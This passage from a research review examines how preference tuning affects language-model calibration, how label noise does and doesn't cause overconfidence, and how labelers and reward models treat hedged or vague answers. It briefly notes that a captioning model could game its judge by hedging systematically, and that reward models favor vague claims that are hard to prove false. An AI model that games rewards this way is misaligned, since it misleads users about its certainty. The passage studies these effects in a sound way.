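Temperature scaling fits one temperature per model, while calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the released model on 3,000 similar questions, using cross-entropy loss on the letter of the correct answer. This fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On a separate science test, ARC-Challenge, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, but temperature scaling did about as well for Tulu and slightly better for Vicuna. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the answers of models fine-tuned this way to those of the original models in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so the fine-tuning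 didn't generally make their answers worse.

A variant also trained the models on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%, but left expected calibration error (ECE) between 5% and 10%. To limit this error, the researchers repeatedly grouped questions by confidence, measured each group's accuracy, and used a calibration term to train the model's confidence toward that accuracy. When they used only this term, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

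They explain the trade-off with an accuracy threshold. Only models below it can become perfectly calibrated without getting more questions wrong. They place most preference-tuned models below the threshold, but don't know where it lies for a given architecture.

The four models can't be used to estimate how common overconfidence is, because the researchers chose them for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. Vicuna's developers trained it only by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, although the researchers describe it as an RLHF model. On MMLU, a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 59%, while both figures were 58% for the Llama model it was built from. Imitating example answers can evidently cause overconfidence without preference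 labels.

The repair doesn't identify the cause either. Training on correct answers with a loss that favors calibration could help whatever had caused the overconfidence.

#### Confidence from repeated answers

Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence about preference tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Mistral-7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version that was then further trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. A language model produced the preference labels for this DPO run, so the result is evidence about the training method more than about human disagreement.

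They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 45 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 90%. By this measure, a model is overconfident if it repeats the same answer more consistently than its accuracy justifies, so the measure connects calibration directly to output randomness.

The team ran more than 650 evaluations on math and trivia questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident, but not on every task. When tuned models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on grade-school math and overconfident on a harder set. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on math, because their most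 common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of samples.

#### More training on a model that was already tuned

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three training methods on the same data. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it on seven benchmark tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

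| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best. Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and GRPO make confidence less reliable, but both methods reduced expected calibration error (ECE) compared with the starting model. Only DPO reduced AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

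They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, DPO lowered ECE from 25.5% to 17.2% when the model had no supporting documents, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%. The starting model was already miscalibrated, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO affects a well-calibrated one.

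Calibration varied widely among other released models in the study. On the four classification tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 15% and 36% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and between 2% and 9% for GLM-4 9B.

#### Missing data for recent models

Few developers now publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence therefore comes mainly from small open models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) again finds notable overconfidence in Tulu, OLMo 2, Mistral and Vicuna models, but Xiao, Hou and colleagues had already tested most of these.

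### Findings of little or mixed harm

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers. They measured LLaMA-7B's ECE on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU through instruction tuning and RLHF. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and the effect was larger with longer training, and with a synthetic dataset of many similar examples than with a varied one written by volunteers. Three epochs of RLHF then did not significantly worsen calibration further.

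The study's RLHF method may have limited the damage to calibration. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the study's instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration less than training all the weights did. RLHF also started from a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated. The study shows that this kind of RLHF can be harmless to calibration, but a longer run that trains all the weights might still harm it.

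*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) shows that the result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. It compares base and tuned versions of models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on several multiple-choice tests. Tuning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in some cases, such as OLMo-7B on a sentence-completion test.

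They also used static calibration error, which checks the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top one, and measured confidence in three ways:

| Source of confidence | Change in static calibration error after tuning |
|---|---|
| Sum of the scores for all the tokens in an option's text | Higher or almost unchanged |
| Lowest token score in an option's text | Lower in some cases, by 1% to 6% of its earlier value |
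| Score for the option's letter | Higher for every model and task |

Answer options can share most of their text, as when four masses differ only in their exponent. Using letters instead removes this overlap, so Oh and Hwang consider it the stricter method. They conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under strict conditions.

Tuning changes how a model responds to instructions and answer formats, so calibration error measured on answer letters may partly reflect the format. The study also compares base models with finished ones, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning.

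Together with the Mistral comparison, these studies suggest that both stages can harm calibration. How much each contributes depends on the data, how many weights change, and how researchers measure confidence.

### Why label noise doesn't prevent overconfidence

The conflict with classification comes mostly from confusing the probability that a labeler prefers an answer with the probability that the policy produces it. DPO applies cross-entropy loss to the labeler's preference probability, which it models as $\sigma(\beta m)$. If everyone prefers A but 20% of labels are flipped, the best fitted value is 80%, as in classification. A classifier uses that 80% as its confidence in A. But if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO policy turns those 4-to-1 odds into about a million to 1, so the noise barely shows in its outputs.

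Xie and colleagues similarly distinguish DPO, which fits the probability of a preference, from supervised fine-tuning, which fits the probability of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this difference matters. A model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence could reduce its cross-entropy loss by giving its most likely answers slightly less probability on those questions. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict its own likely answers before it starts writing. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. DPO and reinforcement learning don't directly reward the correction, so calibration can get worse, although the theory doesn't imply that it must.

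#### Preference collapse on multiple-choice questions

A loss that doesn't protect calibration could leave a model either overconfident or underconfident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the usual overconfidence to *preference collapse*, the amplification of a majority preference. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

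Two results support them. Soft Preference Learning, which weakens the collapse, also reduced calibration error. Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error in their four models, as we would expect if much of that error came from a general sharpening of probabilities. The remaining error must have other causes, or vary too much between questions for one temperature to fix.

The argument is weakest where it moves from preference data to multiple-choice answers. Preference data mostly compares written answers, so the formula for those answers doesn't directly predict the odds a model gives A over B on a multiple-choice question. A stronger test would check whether models with more collapse on preference pairs are also more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The paper's main experiments measure the overconfidence but don't make this comparison.

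#### Grading that rewards guessing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also blame the way benchmarks score answers, following a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

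This explains why a model might guess instead of declining to answer, but not why it would be overconfident, since it could still give its guess a probability of 30%. The overconfidence comes from another effect of rewarding correct answers. Suppose the evidence makes A 60% likely to be right and B 40% likely. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favors the second model, whose sampled answers imply 100% confidence in A.

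This effect does not depend on labelers, so it may matter most in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Reward models could add to it in RLHF if they give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, a bias that *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tries to correct.

None of these explanations requires noisy labels. Under the formula, random flips make the policy less sharp, so they should reduce overconfidence if they change it at all. But if most labelers share an error and prefer a false answer, the model can become more certain of that answer.

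### An experiment that would measure the effect of noise

Several studies have varied the share of flipped labels in preference data, but no published experiment appears to have then measured the tuned model's calibration. Wang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of labels but measured win rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO's win rate against a version trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped, while the paper's own method stayed between 53% and 55%. A lower win rate means worse answers, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less confident in them.

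A useful experiment would vary only the labels, starting every run from the same supervised model and using the same prompts, answer pairs, loss, $\beta$ and number of training steps. The number of steps matters because longer training can change calibration even without noise. When Khan and Misri trained their classifier on 143 clean examples for 54 epochs instead of 4, its ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. If each run stopped at its own lowest validation loss, the noisy runs might be shorter, which would mix the effect of noise with the effect of training length.

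The condition without added flips would need labels known to be correct, so an ordinary preference dataset wouldn't be suitable. In UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on held-out pairs, although they had flipped none of them. Pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer to a factual question would avoid this problem. The experiment could then compare random flips with errors concentrated on particular misconceptions.

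Researchers would also have to measure confidence the same way after every run, ideally from both the probabilities of the answer letters and repeated answers. They shouldn't refit the temperature on the noisy labels. They should report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE, because ECE could stay the same while overconfidence turned into underconfidence.

The table gives the odds formula's testable predictions for the running example, with clean labels split 90/10, noisy labels split 74/26 and an undecided reference model. The predictions assume that the favored answer is right on 80% of test questions in every run, and that the preferences carry over fully to those questions. In the early-stopping row, both runs stop when the clean-label run reaches odds of 9 to 1.

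| Training | Confidence, clean labels | Confidence, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$, stopped early | 90% (10 points too high) | 79% (1 point too low) |
| $\beta = 0.1$, at the optimum | Nearly 100% (20 points too high) | Nearly 100% (20 points too high) |
| $\beta = 1$, at the optimum | 90% (10 points too high) | 74% (6 points too low) |

Label noise could therefore improve calibration in a run that stops early, by canceling some of the overconfidence that tuning causes. With a small $\beta$, this benefit should disappear as training continues. If confidence instead rose with the flip rate while accuracy stayed the same, the formula would be missing an important effect of noise.

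## Whether disagreement produces hedged wording

Disagreement among labelers can teach a model to hedge in one direct way. If labelers disagree about the best answer but all rank a hedged answer second, the hedged answer can win every pairwise vote. Whether this happens depends on how labelers and reward models treat hedges. Most measurements show a bias against expressions of doubt, though answers that present several views do better.

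### A hedge as a shared second choice

Suppose someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labelers compare three answers: "gold", "silver" and "it depends on the person". They rank them as follows:

| Share of labelers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 45% | Gold, it depends, silver |
| 45% | Silver, it depends, gold |
| 10% | It depends, then gold and silver in either order |

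The hedge beats "gold" 55/45 because it gets votes from the 45% who prefer silver and the 10% who rank the hedge first. It beats "silver" by the same margin, and gold and silver tie. A Bradley-Terry reward model can fit these splits exactly by scoring the hedge log(55/45), or 0.20, above each rival. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the policy favors the hedge over each rival by $(55/45)^{10}$, or 7.4 to 1. The hedge then makes up 7.4/(7.4 + 1 + 1), or 79%, of samples, although only 10% of labelers rank it first.

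The remaining 10% of labelers decide the outcome. The table shows how the outcome changes if they rank the hedge last instead, and how label errors and the reference model affect it.

| Case | Hedge against each rival | Hedge's share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10% rank the hedge first | 55/45 | 79% |
| The same, with 20% of labels flipped | 53/47 | 62% |
| Last 10% rank the hedge last | 45/55 | 6% |
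| The same, with 20% of labels flipped | 47/53 | 13% |
| Last 10% rank the hedge first, but the reference model gives it a tenth as often as each rival | 55/45 | 27% |

Random flips pull the hedge's share toward one third, its share under the reference model, so they make hedging less common when labelers favor the hedge and more common when they don't. When labelers sincerely disagree over gold and silver, the hedge can win, but whether it does depends on their opinion of the hedge itself. They also need to see it, and few comparisons will include a hedge if the model that writes the candidate answers rarely hedges.

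In this example the hedge is a Condorcet winner, the term *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and other work on voting use for an option that a majority prefers to each alternative. A model can also favor the majority's second choice over its first. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy did so by about 21 to 1. If that second choice were a hedged answer, the model would usually hedge even though most labelers wanted the same plain answer.

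A compromise can also lose even when it would serve people best. Suppose that in the necklace example, 90% of labelers value their favorite plain answer at 10, the hedge at 9 and the other plain answer at 0. The remaining 10% value both plain answers at 5 and the hedge at 4. The hedge is worth 8.5 on average and each plain answer 5, but the hedge loses to each plain answer by 45% to 55% and appears in 6% of samples. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which a "compromise candidate" has the highest total value but loses because it is no one's top choice.

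### How labelers treat expressed doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, labelers chose answers with expressions of doubt 9% less often than plain ones. Labelers in these datasets apparently disliked expressions of doubt without favoring expressions of certainty.

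A bias this small could still suppress hedging. If it means that hedged answers win 45.5% of comparisons with plain ones, a hedge would appear in about 8% of samples in the necklace example. But these counts don't show that the wording caused the choice. A model may hedge more on questions it is less able to answer, so some of the rejected answers may have lost because they were wrong or incomplete.

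Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers couldn't tell which caused the other, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters in their first experiment penalized refusals more than any other fault.

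The researchers' check on factual errors is stronger evidence. They annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' annotations, leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Adding more labelers wouldn't correct these mistakes if most labelers make them.

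Both studies compare models as well as labels. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions, prompting them to express certainty or doubt. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way.

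Without such a request, only 5% of the answers from nine released models contained any phrase of either kind. People seem to read answers without such phrases as confident. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones.

### How reward models treat expressed doubt

Zhou and colleagues also used an OpenAssistant reward model, trained on the datasets they searched, to score different phrasings of answers to questions about countries' capitals. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and doubtful phrasing predicts that 99.7% of labelers would choose the plain one. The human choices in the datasets were far closer to even. A reward model may well exaggerate a mild human dislike of hedging,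 although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital and very little of a long reply.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on questions with known answers. They wrote each answer twice, once plainly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. But hedging the correct answer made the models prefer it to a plain wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average. The drop was smallest for the OpenAssistant model, at 9.4 points, and ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer models. The older model was close to guessing on some tasks and had less accuracy to lose, so the newer models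 aren't necessarily more biased.

The researchers then removed the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component of every activation that lay along that difference. The table shows how often the reward models preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one on MMLU, before and after the correction.

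| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.9% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 55.6% | 79.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46.3% | 73.0% |

The correction also revealed that Skywork-Llama-8B encoded some information about which questions were hard for it, which its bias against doubtful wording had hidden. Before the correction, the model preferred the plain wording of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could pick out the correct answer to that question. Afterwards, it preferred the plain wording 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% on questions it got wrong. Its average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

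The bias against hedging isn't universal. Even before correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on one of the four question sets. Training can also make a reward model favor hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs whose chosen answers contained more hedge words. The correlation between its reward gaps and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26, although the chosen answers were also longer. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies with their corrected reward models, so their study doesn't show how much hedging the correction would restore.

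### Correcting rewards for stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* comes closer to such a test, though it expresses confidence in numbers instead of words. The study added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each answer and compared how reward models rated the same answer with a high score and with a low one. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence version, even when labelers had rejected the answer.

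They tried two corrections. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and +0.8 at 10%. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the recent average.

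The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. ECE here compares stated confidence with accuracy.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 71.8% | 46.1% | 41.1% |
| PPO | 17.3% | 76.4% | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 22.2% | 77.5% | 54.8% | 44.1% |
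| The same, with corrected reward model | 12.1% | 77.1% | 39.9% | 47.0% |
| The same, with corrected reward calculation | 4.6% | 77.0% | 34.9% | 44.6% |

Ordinary PPO slightly improved calibration here, which fits poorly with the researchers' general conclusion that it harms calibration. The third and fourth rows give a clearer comparison because only the reward model differs. When training included requests for confidence, the biased reward model made calibration worse than at the start, while the corrected one improved it.

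However, stated confidence still distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.59 (0.5 is chance) in every row for both tests. The corrections seem mostly to have lowered confidence overall, which reduces ECE for an overconfident model.

The corrected reward model may also link disagreement to stated confidence. If 74% of labelers choose answer A and 26% reject it, the new loss is lowest when the reward model prefers a confident A to an unconfident A with 74% probability. If labelers split evenly, it would prefer neither. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the power $1/\beta$ would turn 74% into near-certainty again, so the policy would almost always state high confidence in A. The researchers also selected pairs in which one answer was clearly better, which probably excluded many pairs that divided labelers.

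### Several views, clarifying questions and vague claims

The studies above tested phrases such as "I'm not sure", but a model can also respond to an unclear question by covering several readings of it or by asking what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues tested how AI judges score these two approaches. They took answers by Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to prompts that left out necessary details, and had GPT-4o sort them by type. The judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

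They found a similar pattern in WildBench, though in very few cases. Among the 50 prompts that their classifier ranked as most divisive, eight were unclear. On six of these, one of the models had asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, clarification would lose at least five of the six 11% of the time. On another 21 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time.

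Judges also preferred some kinds of refusal to others. In MultiPref pairs where both answers refused and annotators disagreed, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons and lost 12%. Refusals that simply said the model couldn't comply won 22% and lost 71%. AI judges therefore seem to accept caution when the answer also offers something useful. This could also explain the scores for unclear prompts, because a clarifying question doesn't help the user until the next turn, which the judge doesn't see.

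Human labelers don't all like such answers either. MultiPref's annotators disagreed about the actual reply to the necklace question, which said that it depends on the person. If a hedged answer divides labelers, it can't serve as their shared second choice.

Vague answers also avoid commitment, but without admitting doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a specific answer, which explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, with a vague one, which says that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". The researchers rewrote answers to research questions to make them vaguer and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Reward models preferred the vague version much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Further training on examples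 in which the vague answer loses reduced that disagreement by 22.8 percentage points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labelers may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. If so, a policy trained on these rewards could avoid both "I'm not sure" and any claim specific enough to be wrong. Its answers might look cautious without showing readers which parts were likely to be wrong.

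### Hedging from guidelines and direct training

A model may hedge because its developer asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT gave long hedging answers partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues write that developers tell systems such as Claude and GPT not to answer only one interpretation of an unclear prompt.

Such instructions produce hedging because labelers agree in choosing hedged answers. If a guideline tells labelers to prefer balanced answers on contested questions, and 90% of their choices follow it, the hedged answer beats each alternative 90/10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy then almost always hedges, whether the labelers' own opinions on the question split 50/50 or 95/5. A chatbot that presents both sides of a political dispute is therefore poor evidence that its labelers disagreed about the dispute,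 since they may have agreed completely about how a chatbot should answer.

Developers can also set the amount of hedging through the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains an image-captioning model with a judge that compares the claims in its captions. The model could game this judge by hedging systematically, so the training code counts words such as "possibly" and "seems" and sets an allowance based on the caption's length. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. In this setting, the model can start or stop hedging without any disagreement among labelers.

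*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to match their hedges to their own uncertainty. The tuned models did this better than the originals, but two of the three versions had their largest failures on questions where the model was highly confident, and some of those answers were less decisive than they should have been.

### Whether hedges appear where they are needed

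Hedging where labelers disagree is a different skill from hedging where the model is likely to be wrong. Labelers may disagree about matters of taste, such as necklaces, without either answer being false, and they may agree on a popular misconception. Useful hedging mostly requires the model to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, which released models do poorly.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, without being asked to hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but wording only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

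The same study includes questions that leave out whom or what they refer to. These questions are the nearest available test of hedging under disagreement, because unclear prompts are a common reason for labelers to disagree. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In only 27 of 471 attempts to answer an incomplete question did models state an assumption or point out that something was missing.

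In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared hedges with other signs of uncertainty. They trained a small model on human ratings to turn phrases such as "I guess" into confidence scores. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Agreement between repeated answers |
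|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, the variation between the model's answers predicted errors much better than its wording did. A user who read only one answer would usually not have known that the model was uncertain. Hedges did better on SimpleQA, perhaps partly because the researchers counted refusals to answer as zero confidence. Telling the model to hedge helped on all three sets. Tao and colleagues also improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it to express its confidence in words.

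Ordinary preference training would struggle to produce well-placed hedges even with ideal labelers. Suppose labelers always prefer "probably X" to "X" when X is wrong and the plain version when X is right. Suppose also that the model can't distinguish between questions within some category, and that it is right on a fixed share of them. The share of labels for the plain version then equals the model's accuracy, and with an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds formula gives:

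| Model's accuracy in the category | Share of answers it hedges |
|---|---|
| 45% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 12% |
| 80% | 1 in a million |

A person who is right 80% of the time should say "probably", but this model would almost never say it, because the plain version was better in most individual cases. Labelers who dislike doubt, or who miss errors in assertive answers, would push the threshold for leaving out "probably" below 50%.

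No published study appears to have tested whether tuned models hedge more on prompts that divided their labelers. MultiPref would suit such a test because it has four labels for every pair of responses. Researchers could tune a model on all the labels and count the hedges in its answers before and after tuning, separately for prompts on which labelers disagreed and prompts on which they agreed. The counting can be automated, as in one of the audits in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), where an AI agent searches for contested topics on which a model uses no hedge words.

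The test would also have to account for difficulty, since people may disagree more about questions that models get wrong. It should record whether labelers saw a hedged answer and whether they preferred it. If disagreement produces hedging through compromise, hedges should become more common on prompts where labelers disagreed and the hedged answer won its comparisons, but not on prompts with equal disagreement where labelers saw only unhedged answers.
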